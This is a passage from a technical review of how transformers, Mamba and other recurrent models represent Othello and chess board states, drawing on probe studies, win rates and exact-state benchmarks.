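They suggest that the end of the game allows shortcuts. Few squares are empty by then, and any given empty square is more likely to be legal, so a model might use a rule like "this square is empty and has opposing discs around it". But editing the decoded board late in the game still changed the model's predictions in the expected way, so the model had not stopped using the board.

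OthelloGPT's late-game predictions are imperfect, whether they come from shortcuts or something else. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba) reports the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. It stays low for most of the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is consistent with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction, because a model can rank a legal move first and still give some probability to illegal ones.

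So a model can need less than the full board for its next prediction. One reason it computes the rest anyway is that later tokens will use it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested this with a "myopic" version of OthelloGPT. In ordinary training, a mistake at move 40 also adjusts what the model computes at move 10, because move 40 attends to move 10. Myopic training blocks this, so the computation at each token is trained only for that token's own prediction. Probes found the board much less well represented in the myopic model. The comparison isn't clean, since myopic training was less stable and the model ended up worse at the game. Still, on this task a transformer seems to do some of its board computation early for later tokens to use, rather than deferring all of it until it is needed.

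### How the transformer works out the flips

A person tracking an Othello game would keep the current board in mind and update it after each move. A transformer can't do this. Suppose it finishes computing the board at layer 5. When layer 5 processes move 20, it reads the vector for move 19 as it was on entering layer 5, before that board was finished. Only layer 6 can read the finished board for move 19, which is too late to compute the board for move 20 at layer 5. As Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg point out, updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as the game has moves, and OthelloGPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

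Linear probes showed that the model marks which discs each move flips, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed flips and false alarms) of 94.8 at layer 3, counting from 0, and 97.1 at layer 5. This can't be part of a step-by-step update, although it looks like one, so the model must be able to estimate flips without a fully computed board.

OthelloGPT seems to compute much of the board state with a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh, Wen and colleagues, describes a second-layer neuron that roughly follows this rule: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is usually right because the player who took A4 probably trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, and that player is the opponent of whoever moves next. It can fail when A4 was legal because of a diagonal,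 since then nothing in row 4 has to flip.

The rule uses only the latest move and a list of occupied squares, which are both available after the first attention step. It doesn't use colours, so the model does not need the old board to compute the new one. Individual rules are sometimes wrong, and other rules in the same or later layers have to outweigh them. This would explain why probe accuracy climbs gradually over five or six layers instead of jumping at one. It also explains how OthelloGPT can outperform the doubling scheme.

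Singh and colleagues looked for rules of this kind automatically. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, at most four yes-or-no questions deep, to predict the neuron's activity from the board, the latest move and the discs that had just flipped. In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond when a particular move becomes legal along a particular line. The model therefore has early rules that estimate the board and later rules that turn the board into legal moves.

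They then checked whether the model relies on these neurons. For a given square, they switched off the neurons linked to one pattern that makes it legal, such as a certain diagonal, and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first kind of position and 0.76% of the second. This tenfold difference is in the direction expected if the model relies on these neurons. But in more than nine out of ten positions of the first kind, the probability did not fall that far, so the model must have other ways of finding legal moves.

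More than half the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a short rule, and some of these may not follow local rules. Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. Zhang (2026), in a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, trained a transformer on a 6×6 version of the game and replaced its feed-forward layers with versions built from more interpretable units. In the first layer, simple game rules described 58.1% of these units almost perfectly. Local rules are probably the main mechanism in the early layers, but the evidence is not strong enough to call OthelloGPT a "bag of rules".

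### Recurrent models on the same games

The best comparison across architectures comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 to predict the next move in the same 20 million Othello games. All five had a width of 768 but different numbers of layers, partly because two Mamba layers correspond roughly to one transformer layer, so the models are not matched in size.

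Vafa and colleagues retrain the model on a small new task, so unlike a linear probe, their test changes the model's own weights. Each board gets a random label, 0 or 1. The model is trained on 100 labelled positions and then labels positions it hasn't seen. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If the model generalises by board, two move orders that lead to the same board should get the same label each time, which they call *respecting state*. Positions with different boards should often get different labels, which they call *distinguishing state*. Both scores run from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). A model needs to do well on both, because one that gives every position the same label respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish it at all.

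The table also includes a more ordinary test, in which each model was retrained to predict whether Black or White has more discs on the board.

| Model | Layers | Top move legal | Respects state | Distinguishes state | Majority colour: pre-trained (from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 6 | 99.2% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% (75.5%) |
| LSTM | 6 | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 90.1% (78.6%) |
| Transformer | 12 | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% (75.4%) |
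| Mamba | 24 | 99.9% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 93.7% (81.6%) |
| Mamba-2 | 24 | 99.9% | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0% (82.1%) |

All five models almost always pick a legal move, and Mamba and the transformer are tied on this measure. But the measure is lenient, because a model has to find only one legal move in each position.

None of the models scores close to 1 on both state measures. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models do not use the board as their basis for learning new tasks, and the transformer's results support this. Before training on Othello, the transformer scored 0.71 for respecting state and 0.84 for distinguishing it. After training, the first score was unchanged and the second was lower.

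Mamba and the transformer perform similarly here. Mamba distinguishes boards somewhat better, by a little over twice the standard error of the gap. The transformer scores higher on respecting state with 100 labelled examples (0.70 to 0.68) but lower with 500 (0.58 to 0.65). To get many move orders that reach the same board, Vafa and colleagues computed the state scores from 210 ten-move openings that all lead to one position. These scores therefore don't show whether Mamba's memory of early moves fades by move 50.

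The majority-colour test is more informative on that point because it uses whole games and because counting discs requires the colour of nearly every square. The gain from pre-training measures how much useful information the model picked up by learning to predict moves. The transformer gains 20 points, Mamba-2 gains 15, Mamba and the LSTM about 12 each, and the RNN under 4. Mamba-2 has the highest final accuracy, followed by the transformer. These two also lead, less than about a point apart, on two similar tasks that compare discs in the top and bottom halves of the board and discs along the edges. So a state-space model can learn roughly as much about the board from these games as a transformer can.

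Vafa and colleagues conclude that models with better state scores transfer better, but their own numbers don't support this. The paper reports correlations of up to 0.97 between the state scores and accuracy on these tasks, but leaves out the signs. When recomputed, the correlations are about −0.48 for majority colour and −0.96 for the edge task, so a better combined score goes with lower accuracy. This is mostly due to one model, the untrained RNN. It does badly on the tasks but distinguishes state almost perfectly (0.99), which makes its combined score, a ratio, about five times that of any other model.

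The finding that the models instead learn which moves are legal is more convincing. When retrained to output the whole board, the Mamba models struggled, but their wrong boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right ones. Mamba's state score for telling two different boards apart was 0.49 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.73 when they didn't. The transformer scored 0.46 and 0.63, and the other three models showed the same pattern. The training task rewards predicting legal moves, and the finding fits the late-game shortcuts in OthelloGPT. It does not conflict with linear probes that read 99% of squares from a transformer, because a model can contain the information and still not rely on it when it learns something new from 100 examples.

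None of these results shows at which layer the board becomes readable in Mamba, because Vafa and colleagues did not fit linear probes layer by layer. The developer alxndrTL has published a project, othello_mamba, whose code could produce a layer-by-layer comparison. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *mamba.py* documentation describes it as a full training example that lets the user train Mamba or Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, from scratch and easily swap in a transformer. The description gives no accuracies for Mamba or the transformer.

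The result of that comparison may depend on how the probe labels the discs. "Mine" and "yours" suit a transformer, which recomputes the board at each token. They would be hard to keep in a recurrent memory, because every disc that doesn't flip changes its label at every move, and Mamba's memory update cannot flip a sign. Black and white are much easier to store, since a disc's colour changes only when it flips. However, the readout weights C_t can be positive or negative, so a layer with information about whose turn it is could store discs as black and white and output them as "mine" and "yours". A probe for "mine" and "yours" would then do well on Mamba's residual stream and badly on its memory, and a probe for black and white would do the reverse.

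## Chess game transcripts: a 50-million-parameter Mamba against a matched transformer

A chess square has 13 possible states, compared with three in Othello. Most chess models learn from games that people were trying to win, so good predictions depend on the players' strength as well as the positions of the pieces. The chess Mamba and transformer are also more closely matched than the Othello models of Vafa and colleagues, because they have the same number of parameters and the same training schedule. The chess comparison uses the training recipe and probing method from earlier work on transformers alone.

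### Reading the board from a chess transformer

Karvonen trained two GPT models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. Both read games character by character in PGN, the standard chess notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). The smaller model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so memorised games can't explain these rates.

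The best probes on the 16-layer model got 99.6% of squares right, the figure quoted earlier, and the best on the 8-layer model got 99.1%. Under Garg's rescaling, with the 75% from networks with random weights as the floor, these become 0.98 and 0.96. Because empty squares are common and easy, Karvonen also calculated an F1 score for each kind of piece. Probes on the 16-layer model scored between 0.983 and 0.998 on every kind, so they read rare pieces about as well as pawns. Probes on the random network scored between 0.47 and 0.67.

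Board accuracy peaks later than one might expect in both models, three quarters of the way up, at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen's blog post that preceded the paper, reports that the 8-layer model computes the board with 98% accuracy by layer 5, whereas the 16-layer model doesn't compute it accurately until layer 11. So the deeper model could have computed it much sooner. Karvonen suggests that it computes many things in parallel. Training rewards only the final prediction, so it doesn't favor computing the board early. Layer numbers from these models therefore don't transfer to a 29-layer Mamba.

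In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation, with one token per square. Their probes got 78% of squares right before the first layer, 90% after layer 3 and 95% at layers 6 to 8, then fell to 93% or 94% near the output. The model plays legal moves 99.9% of the time, so the lower peak probably doesn't come from worse play. It may come from the notation, which doesn't name the piece being moved, or from the probes, which were each trained on a single position per game. Both groups found that editing the decoded board changes which moves their models play.

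*Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposes an algorithm for how the layers of a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN games compute the board. Based on the layer profiles, any such algorithm has to fit into about five layers, since the 8-layer model computes the board in that many, but it can also be spread over eleven.

### Which characters show the board

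Probes on these models read the board at full stops, such as the one in "2.", where Black's last move is complete and White is about to play. This is partly because there is no definite board halfway through a move, and partly because linear probes find little board information at some characters, as *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports.

White is always to move at the full stop, so the label "my piece" there always means a white piece. For Black's turns, Karvonen used every second space, the one that follows White's move. A single probe for white and black pieces, trained on every move, got 86% of squares right, compared with 99.2% for probes trained on only one player's turns.

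Davis and colleagues instead divided each full move into five phases (the start and end squares of White's move, the start and end squares of Black's, and any promotion) and trained a separate set of probes for each. They can therefore probe the model at every token, but each probe learns from a fifth of the cases.

Early in a game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a model that had not tracked the moves could get those squares right from the token's position in the transcript. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* measured how much this helps. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a vector as a sum of many features with only a few active at a time. Features from the first layer of the chess model reconstructed the board with an F1 score of 0.52, which fell to 0.01 when pieces on their starting squares were excluded.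 Excluding both those pieces and empty squares lowered the linear probe's score at layer 6 only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the high scores in the middle layers do not depend on unmoved pieces.

The variation between characters fits a mild form of deferred computation. At the full stop, the model must choose among all its pieces, so it needs the whole board. After "N", it needs only the knights and the squares they can reach. A transformer can stop representing the rest of the board there and retrieve it at the next full stop from its stored keys and values. Mamba has to carry the board in its memory through "N", "f" and "3", even if none of it appears in the residual stream at those characters. Probing only at full stops can't distinguish these two cases.

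### Training the two models

HaileyStormC first trained an 11-million-parameter Mamba, which won 37.7% of its games against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting. Karvonen's 25-million-parameter transformer won fewer than 20% after training on a similar number of games. Because the two models differed in data, size and schedule, HaileyStormC then trained a Mamba and a transformer with 50 million parameters each and identical settings.

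Both models trained on 97.4 million games, counting repeats, drawn from four filtered sets of Lichess games that total about 75 million. White won every game. The players' ratings rose in stages, and the learning rate fell at the same points for both models. The transcripts omit move numbers and use 28 characters instead of Karvonen's 32. HaileyStormC padded each batch only to its longest game, so both models learned from the same number of real characters.

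This format is hard for a recurrent model because each character is a token, so the model has to remember a piece's position over more steps. The whole run came to 34.8 billion tokens, or roughly 360 characters per game. The earlier calculation for a knight that sits on f3 for 80 plies assumed one token per ply, and with a = 0.99 it left 45% of the knight's trace in memory. At about four characters per ply, 80 plies take 320 tokens, and only 4% is left. To keep 45%, the average factor has to be about 0.9975.

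The Mamba went through three versions. The first had 48 layers of width 384 and played very badly. The second had 19 layers of width 640. The third, used in the comparison, has 29 layers of width 512 and a memory of 32 numbers per channel. HaileyStormC's rule of thumb is to double the transformer's layer count, then remove a few layers to make room for a larger memory, which gives about 29 layers for a 16-layer transformer. The earlier choices were based on misleading evaluations, because a bug scrambled the token for the letter "c".

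In smaller test runs, increasing the memory size from 16 to 24 numbers per channel, with everything else unchanged, slightly raised the share of legal moves. In another test, a model with 14 layers of width 275 and a memory size of 32 competed with a larger one that had 16 layers of width 336 and a memory size of 16. The larger model won far more games, but the two made illegal moves at similar rates. This is what one would expect if the memory mostly keeps track of the board, although each configuration had only one run.

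The final models are closely but not perfectly matched. HaileyStormC tuned the Mamba's shape over three versions, which favours Mamba. The initial learning rate and other settings came from Karvonen's transformer, which favours the transformer. HaileyStormC later concluded that the learning rate had dropped too early, and there is no way to know which model this hurt more.

### Wins, illegal moves and random openings

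In most tests the opponent was lc0, an engine that combines a neural network with tree search. It ran a network slightly weaker than Stockfish's lowest level. A model that tried five illegal moves lost the game. The table gives win rates from the normal starting position and after 20 random opening moves, with Karvonen's earlier model for comparison.

| Model | Opponent | Normal start | 20 random moves | Share of win rate kept |
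|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 29 layers | lc0 | 74.9% | 45.6% | 61% |
| Transformer, 50 million parameters | lc0 | 71.2% | 42.4% | 60% |
| Karvonen's 16-layer transformer | Stockfish level 0 | 69.6% | 16.7% | 24% |

Mamba leads by 3.7 points from the normal starting position. If each figure comes from 1,000 games, as in HaileyStormC's final test against Stockfish, the standard error of that gap is about 2 points, so the gap alone is weak evidence. But Mamba led in win rate throughout training, so luck in a single evaluation is an unlikely explanation. Luck in the training runs is still possible, because each architecture was trained only once.

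Illegal moves are a better measure of board tracking than wins, and on them Mamba's lead over the transformer was smaller. Mamba usually lost slightly fewer games through illegal attempts and often, but not always, played a higher share of legal moves. In the final test against Stockfish, at two checkpoints and over 1,000 games, it did better on every measure. Its fixed-size memory therefore did not make its play less legal in games of this length. This doesn't show that Mamba tracked the board better, since a model can also avoid illegal moves by playing safe, common ones.

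Random openings put both models in positions unlike their training games, and the number of games they win falls by almost exactly the same proportion. HaileyStormC also varied the number of random moves from 5 to 35, and Mamba's lead shrank as the number rose. Ten random moves hurt both models most at the very start of the game and less later on. HaileyStormC takes the similar drops as a sign that Mamba's internal state is stable.

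Win rate is a poor measure of board tracking, though. Karvonen suspected that after 20 random opening moves, the 16-layer model predicted weak play because the opening looked like weak play. A probe for player skill classed 99.4% of randomly opened games as low skill. Adding a "high skill" direction to the model's vectors raised its win rate on such games from 16.7% to 43.2%, so much of the drop in win rate did not come from losing track of the pieces.

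This may also explain why HaileyStormC's models held up so much better. HaileyStormC credits cleaner data and training on Lichess games instead of games between engines, but Karvonen's paper describes its models as trained on Lichess games too. One remaining difference is that White wins every game in HaileyStormC's data, so a model trained on it has less reason to predict weak moves for White after a strange opening. The weaker opponent probably helped as well.

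### What the Mamba probes read

HaileyStormC trained linear probes on the final Mamba for three quantities: lc0's evaluation of the position after Mamba's latest move, how much that move changed the evaluation, and the material balance (one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, and so on). The probes were trained on 14,000 games and tested on 5,000. Results are given for each combination of layer and move number.

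Accuracy for material balance was high across most of the grid, and for part of the game it was already high at layer zero, the lowest. The two evaluation probes showed similar patterns, with the change in evaluation slightly easier to read. Accuracy was low at a few scattered layers, with no gradual decline before them or gradual recovery after them. HaileyStormC infers from this that Mamba can build and use these representations within a single layer.

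The material result at the lowest layer has a simpler explanation. Material is nearly always equal in the opening, so a probe that always answers "zero" would rarely be wrong there. PGN marks every capture with an "x", so later in the game a single number in memory that rises by one when White captures and falls by one when Black does would give a rough material balance without tracking the board. HaileyStormC describes neither a baseline of this kind nor a probe on an untrained Mamba.

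Two layers could even compute the material balance exactly. The lower layer records the last piece to arrive on each square, overwriting the previous entry, which it can do because PGN names the piece that moves. When a capture takes place on e5, the captured piece must be the last one that arrived there, so the upper layer can add its value to a running total. (Castling, en passant and promotion need extra rules.) This scheme never clears the square a piece leaves, so a model could have perfect material counts while its record of the board still shows pieces on squares they left long ago.

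The scattered bad layers are also weak evidence that a single layer builds the representation. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so later blocks would have to repeatedly rebuild the material balance after earlier ones had erased it. More likely, the probes failed to train at those layers, or they read each block's own output instead of the stream. HaileyStormC refers only to layer activations, which could mean either the stream or the block outputs. If the probes read block outputs, a low score means that the block added nothing about material, and a high score may mean that it copied the balance from an earlier layer. Training a one-layer Mamba on the same games would be a much more direct test.

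In 1,500 games, HaileyStormC found hardly any correlation between material balance and the lc0 evaluations used as probe targets. HaileyStormC calls this expected, but it is surprising, because a player who is a rook up usually has the better position. Until someone explains the weak correlation, the evaluation probes are hard to interpret.

The project applies all three probes to the Mamba and describes none on the matched transformer. It leaves the contents of individual squares to future work. Karvonen's per-square results come from a different transformer, different data and a different target. So the best-matched pair of chess models can be compared on play, but not on the layers at which the board becomes readable.

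### Does the same position give the same vector?

A model that tracks only the position should represent it the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of 1.d4 d5 2.c4 and 1.c4 d5 2.d4, which lead to the same board. Davis and colleagues tested whether such move sequences produce similar vectors in their transformer. From 200,000 move sequences, they kept the piece arrangements that came up at least ten times. For each arrangement, they measured the cosine similarity between its vectors and subtracted the average similarity between vectors in general.

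This excess similarity was 0.04 before the first layer, 0.24 after layer 1, 0.49 after layer 6 and 0.70 after layer 12. Chance cannot explain it at any layer. Davis and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is path independent, meaning it depends on the board position and not on the moves that led to it.

The test shows only that sequences with the same arrangement have more similar vectors than random sequences do, not that their vectors are the same. The groups also presumably consist mostly of short openings, because real games soon diverge. Two openings that reach the same board usually contain the same moves in a different order, and attention can collect a list of moves without regard to order. Similarity could therefore rise with depth even in a model that doesn't represent the board. A better control would compare sequences of equal length that share most of their moves but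 end in different positions.

Identity is also not quite the right target. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that two boards with the same pieces can differ in castling rights, en passant captures, the count of moves towards a draw, and the history relevant to repetition. When its search program required all of these to match, most of the apparent repeats disappeared. A model trained on human games has another reason to track how a position was reached, since the order of the opening moves gives some information about who is playing. Karvonen's skill probe could tell weak players from strong ones in 90.5% of cases.

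Path independence might be harder for Mamba than for a transformer. In 1.d4 d5 2.c4, the move d4 comes eight characters before c4, and in 1.c4 d5 2.d4 it comes eight characters after. In a layer with a = 0.99, the earlier move's trace is about 8% smaller, so the memory differs between two identical boards. Upper layers could correct for this, or training could push a close enough to 1 that the difference disappears. Running the same test on HaileyStormC's Mamba would show which, if either, happens.

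## Chess with the full position predicted after every move

Walker and Lyons train networks to output the whole chess position after every move, then count how often the output is right. A probe, by contrast, can only find what a model happened to learn while predicting moves. Their method gives a board reading for every architecture on the same games, which HaileyStormC's matched pair does not.

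### Training on positions instead of moves

The training data are 10 million human games played on Lichess in March 2025, and the human test set has 10,000 games from the following month. Each move is one token in UCI notation, which doesn't name the piece. After each token, the model predicts the 75 labels listed earlier. Four of these labels encode two counters, the move number and the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move (which decides some draws). Walker and Lyons store each counter as two bytes, so it takes two labels with 256 possible values each.

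The output layer has the same form as a linear probe. The transformer's parameter counts fit a design in which a single table of weights turns the last layer's vector into scores for the labels. But training also adjusts the layers below that table, whereas training a probe leaves the network unchanged. The results therefore measure what an architecture can learn to make readable at every step, and they don't show whether the same network would represent the board if it had trained on moves alone. They also don't show how board information varies across layers, since only the last layer has an output. Like the permutation models of Li and colleagues, a transformer trained this way can't put off computing the state until a later step.

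*Grid-Bench* (2026) contrasts this kind of test with studies that infer the state from targeted queries or internal analyses. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares the legal moves in the predicted and true chess positions, without looking inside the model. This measure can miss a misplaced piece if the legal moves are the same, as they often were for the wrong Othello boards that Vafa and colleagues found. Exact-state accuracy counts a position as wrong if any part of it is wrong.

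Walker and Lyons compare a standard transformer with three recurrent models. Mamba-3 rotates pairs of memory numbers, as described earlier. SLiCE comes from Walker, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Linear CDEs*. In the chess version, the memory consists of blocks of eight numbers, and each move selects an 8 × 8 matrix for every block, so any number can feed into the others in its block. The third is Gated DeltaNet. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives its update, which in the notation used earlier for DeltaNet is

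H_t = α (I − β k kᵀ) H_(t−1) + β k vᵀ

The new part is α, a gate between 0 and 1 that can scale down the whole memory at once. In the main version, β can go up to 2, which lets a layer swap two registers.

Each architecture comes in four sizes: one layer of width 128, two of width 256, four of width 384 and six of width 512. These have roughly 3, 8, 18 and 40 million parameters. The totals overstate the size of the small models because the input table has a row for each of 20,480 conceivable moves, of which only 1,968 ever occur. In the smallest transformer, this table takes up 2.6 of the 3.1 million parameters. If every model has such a table, then at the 8-million size the transformer has about 2.6 million parameters outside it, Gated DeltaNet 2.5 million and Mamba-3 3.4 million, so only Mamba-3 has a size advantage over the transformer.

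The tuning was fairer than in most comparisons of this sort. Walker and Lyons ran 108 short trials for every combination of architecture and size, then trained models from scratch with the best settings for four passes through the data. For the largest SLiCE, they used the second-best settings because the best ones became unstable. They did not repeat the final runs with different random seeds, so their confidence intervals cover the choice of test games but not variation between training runs.

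### Human games

The table gives exact-state accuracy on the human test games, in percent.

| Model | 3 million, 1 layer | 8 million, 2 layers | 18 million, 4 layers | 40 million, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 26.7 | 74.4 | 99.86 | 99.96 |
| SLiCE | 41.2 | 96.6 | 99.85 | 99.95 |
| Mamba-3 | 52.0 | 98.1 | 99.94 | 99.99 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 49.5 | 99.1 | 99.93 | 99.96 |

At 8 million parameters, the transformer gets a quarter of positions wrong, while Gated DeltaNet gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong. The transformer tracks 12% of whole games without an error, and Gated DeltaNet tracks 87%. At 18 million parameters, the gap between them almost disappears.

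Depth probably explains a good part of the transformer's jump. Because the tokens don't name the piece, a model has to trace each piece back through its earlier moves. Under the doubling scheme that Fagnou and colleagues analysed, two layers can follow a chain of three moves and four layers a chain of fifteen. In an ordinary game, a queen or king often moves more than three times but seldom more than fifteen. But the larger models are also wider, so we can't separate the effect of depth from that of width using the table.

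Memorised openings don't account for the high scores. About 17% of the move sequences in the human test set, counting every prefix of every game, also occur in the training games. When Walker and Lyons left these out, the largest models still got 99.93% to 99.98% of positions exactly right.

These transformers recover the board far more accurately than probes do on transformers trained to play. Karvonen's best probes would get about 77% of whole boards right if their errors were independent. The settings differ in several ways, but the comparison suggests that probe scores are imperfect because of what move prediction rewards, not because a transformer of similar size can't represent the board more accurately.

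A transformer can fail even with labels at every step. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* trained models to track permutations of variables through Python sessions. A DeltaNet that could swap registers learned the task even when the variables' values appeared only occasionally, while transformers failed even when the values appeared often. Human chess is a much easier test, since most pieces move only a few times.

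### Random games, ply by ply

For a harder test, Walker and Lyons generated 10,000 games in which both sides choose uniformly among the legal moves. Every move token in these games also occurs in the training data, so only the positions and the order of moves are unfamiliar. The next table shows how the exact-state accuracy (in percent) of the 40-million-parameter models changes as these games progress.

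| Plies | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| 80–100 | 89.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 95.1 |
| 160–180 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 86.8 |
| 240–260 | 72.8 | 82.0 | 88.3 | 13.2 |
| 320–340 | 37.6 | 34.5 | 46.4 | 1.3 |
| 400–420 | 0.04 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 0.00 |
| 500–520 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Mamba-3 stays ahead of the transformer throughout, and at plies 400 to 420 it predicts a fifth of positions correctly while the transformer predicts almost none. But the curves don't match what the theory suggested for a leaking memory and a perfect one. SLiCE is slightly better at plies 240 to 260 than at 160 to 180, perhaps because fewer pieces remain. The transformer, which has no memory to leak, loses ten points by ply 100.

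Accuracy per label falls much less than exact-state accuracy. At plies 400 to 420 it is 96.0% for the transformer and 98.4% for Mamba-3, and even at plies 500 to 520 none of the four models falls below 93%. Each position has 75 labels, so a model that got exactly one wrong in every position would score 98.7% per label and zero on exact state. The transformer's 96.0% corresponds to an average of three wrong labels per position. Late in a random game, captures have usually emptied most of the board, so a model can also get many squares right by answering "empty".

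### Gated DeltaNet and the move counters

Gated DeltaNet's score falls from 86.8% to 13.2% in 80 plies, the steepest drop of any model in that stretch. Yet its per-label accuracy at plies 240 to 260 is 98.6%, or about one wrong label per position, as one would expect if it still encoded the board but not the move count.

Gated DeltaNet comes last on the headline measure but second when the two counters are left out. Over all random positions, the largest Gated DeltaNet gets all 64 squares right 87.4% of the time and the labels for turn, castling and en passant 99.9% of the time, but both counters only 65.9% of the time. The other three models get the counters right in 85% to 87% of positions. Without the counters, Mamba-3 scores 92.0%, Gated DeltaNet 87.4%, SLiCE 84.6% and the transformer 81.1%.

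The zeros in the last row of the table probably come from the counters too. The output layer treats each value of a byte as a separate class, like "knight" or "bishop", so a model can learn to output "251" only from games that reach move 251, and hardly any human games do. Even a model that kept a perfect count in its memory would have no trained output for that number. The very late figures are therefore a poor guide to whether the model still tracks the board.

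Gated DeltaNet fails at around move 125, and its output classes and training games don't explain why, because Mamba-3 has the same ones. Walker and Lyons identify the counters as the weak point but not the cause. One possible cause is the update formula. In Mamba, a register can count by keeping its old value (a ≈ 1) and adding one. In Gated DeltaNet, β sets both how much a token writes and how much it erases, so a register that repeatedly writes to the same address with β below 1 approaches a ceiling instead of growing steadily, much as in the parity example earlier. Successive counts get closer together, and once they are too close to tell apart, every later count is wrong, which would look like a sudden collapse. Nobody has checked whether this is what happens.

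Another possible cause is that the models' memory reaches values that never came up in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, argue that this is why recurrent language models fail on long inputs. In one Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048 tokens, the spread of the memory values had almost doubled by token 8,192. After 500 extra training steps in which the model started each text with the memory left over from a different one, such models could handle up to 128,000 tokens. The same may be happening in the chess models, but a general breakdown of memory should damage the board along with the counters, and for Gated DeltaNet the board stays mostly intact.

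### Random moves or long games?

The human test games average 69 plies and the random ones 328, so the drop on random games could come from strange positions, length, or both. To separate these, Walker and Lyons went through the human test games from longest to shortest, paired each with the shortest unused random game that was at least as long, and truncated the random game to match. The two sets then have identical length distributions and differ only in the moves. The table gives exact-state accuracy for the largest models, and its last column counts only the 64 squares.

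| Model | Human games | Random, human lengths | Random, full length | Random, full length, squares only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.4 | 72.9 | 81.3 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.6 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.0 | 81.1 | 92.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.7 | 61.2 | 87.4 |

Most of the drop comes from game length. Random moves alone lower the largest models' scores by 1 to 3.4 points, and the extra plies lower them by a further 18 to 38. Gated DeltaNet ranks second in the length-matched test and last at full length, as one would expect from its trouble with high move numbers.

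Random moves still matter more than these few points suggest, because they raise the share of wrong positions at least thirtyfold (from 0.04% to 2.6% for the transformer, for example). Accuracy drops further in smaller models. At 8 million parameters, the transformer falls from 74.4% on human games to 39.1% on random games of the same length, and Gated DeltaNet falls from 99.1% to 88.4%. A model can evidently get human games right partly by relying on where pieces usually stand, which doesn't help when random moves take a king to the middle of the board.

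The full-length test doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of unfamiliar length, because a late ply is both far from the start and outside the range of most training games. The ply-by-ply table partly separates them. Plenty of human games reach ply 90, so the transformer's ten-point loss by then must come from the moves and how many of them the model has to follow, not from unfamiliar length. Past ply 200 or so, unfamiliar length may become the main cause. According to *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each sequence length, whereas a recurrent network reuses the same update at every step. If that holds for chess, the rare long games in the training set would have taught the transformer very little about ply 400. Training all four models on long random games would show how much of the decline is due to distance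 itself.

### What a simpler update rule costs

Walker and Lyons also trained a simpler counterpart of each recurrent model in the same way. Diagonal SLiCE multiplies each number in memory by its own factor, without mixing them. Mamba-2 is the counterpart of Mamba-3. For Gated DeltaNet, the counterpart limits β to at most 1, so it can blend registers but can't swap them. The table shows how many points of exact-state accuracy the richer update rule adds on random games of human length.

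| Size | SLiCE over diagonal SLiCE | Mamba-3 over Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet over its restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | +9.62 | +3.37 | +1.15 |
| 8 million | +22.18 | +13.20 | +8.05 |
| 18 million | +7.51 | +3.33 | +2.00 |
| 40 million | +5.34 | +3.23 | −0.15 |

The richer rule does better in eleven of twelve comparisons, with the largest margin at 8 million parameters. On human games, the same differences nearly vanish as the models grow. The largest diagonal SLiCE predicts 99.3% of positions correctly, and the largest Mamba-2 predicts 99.9%.

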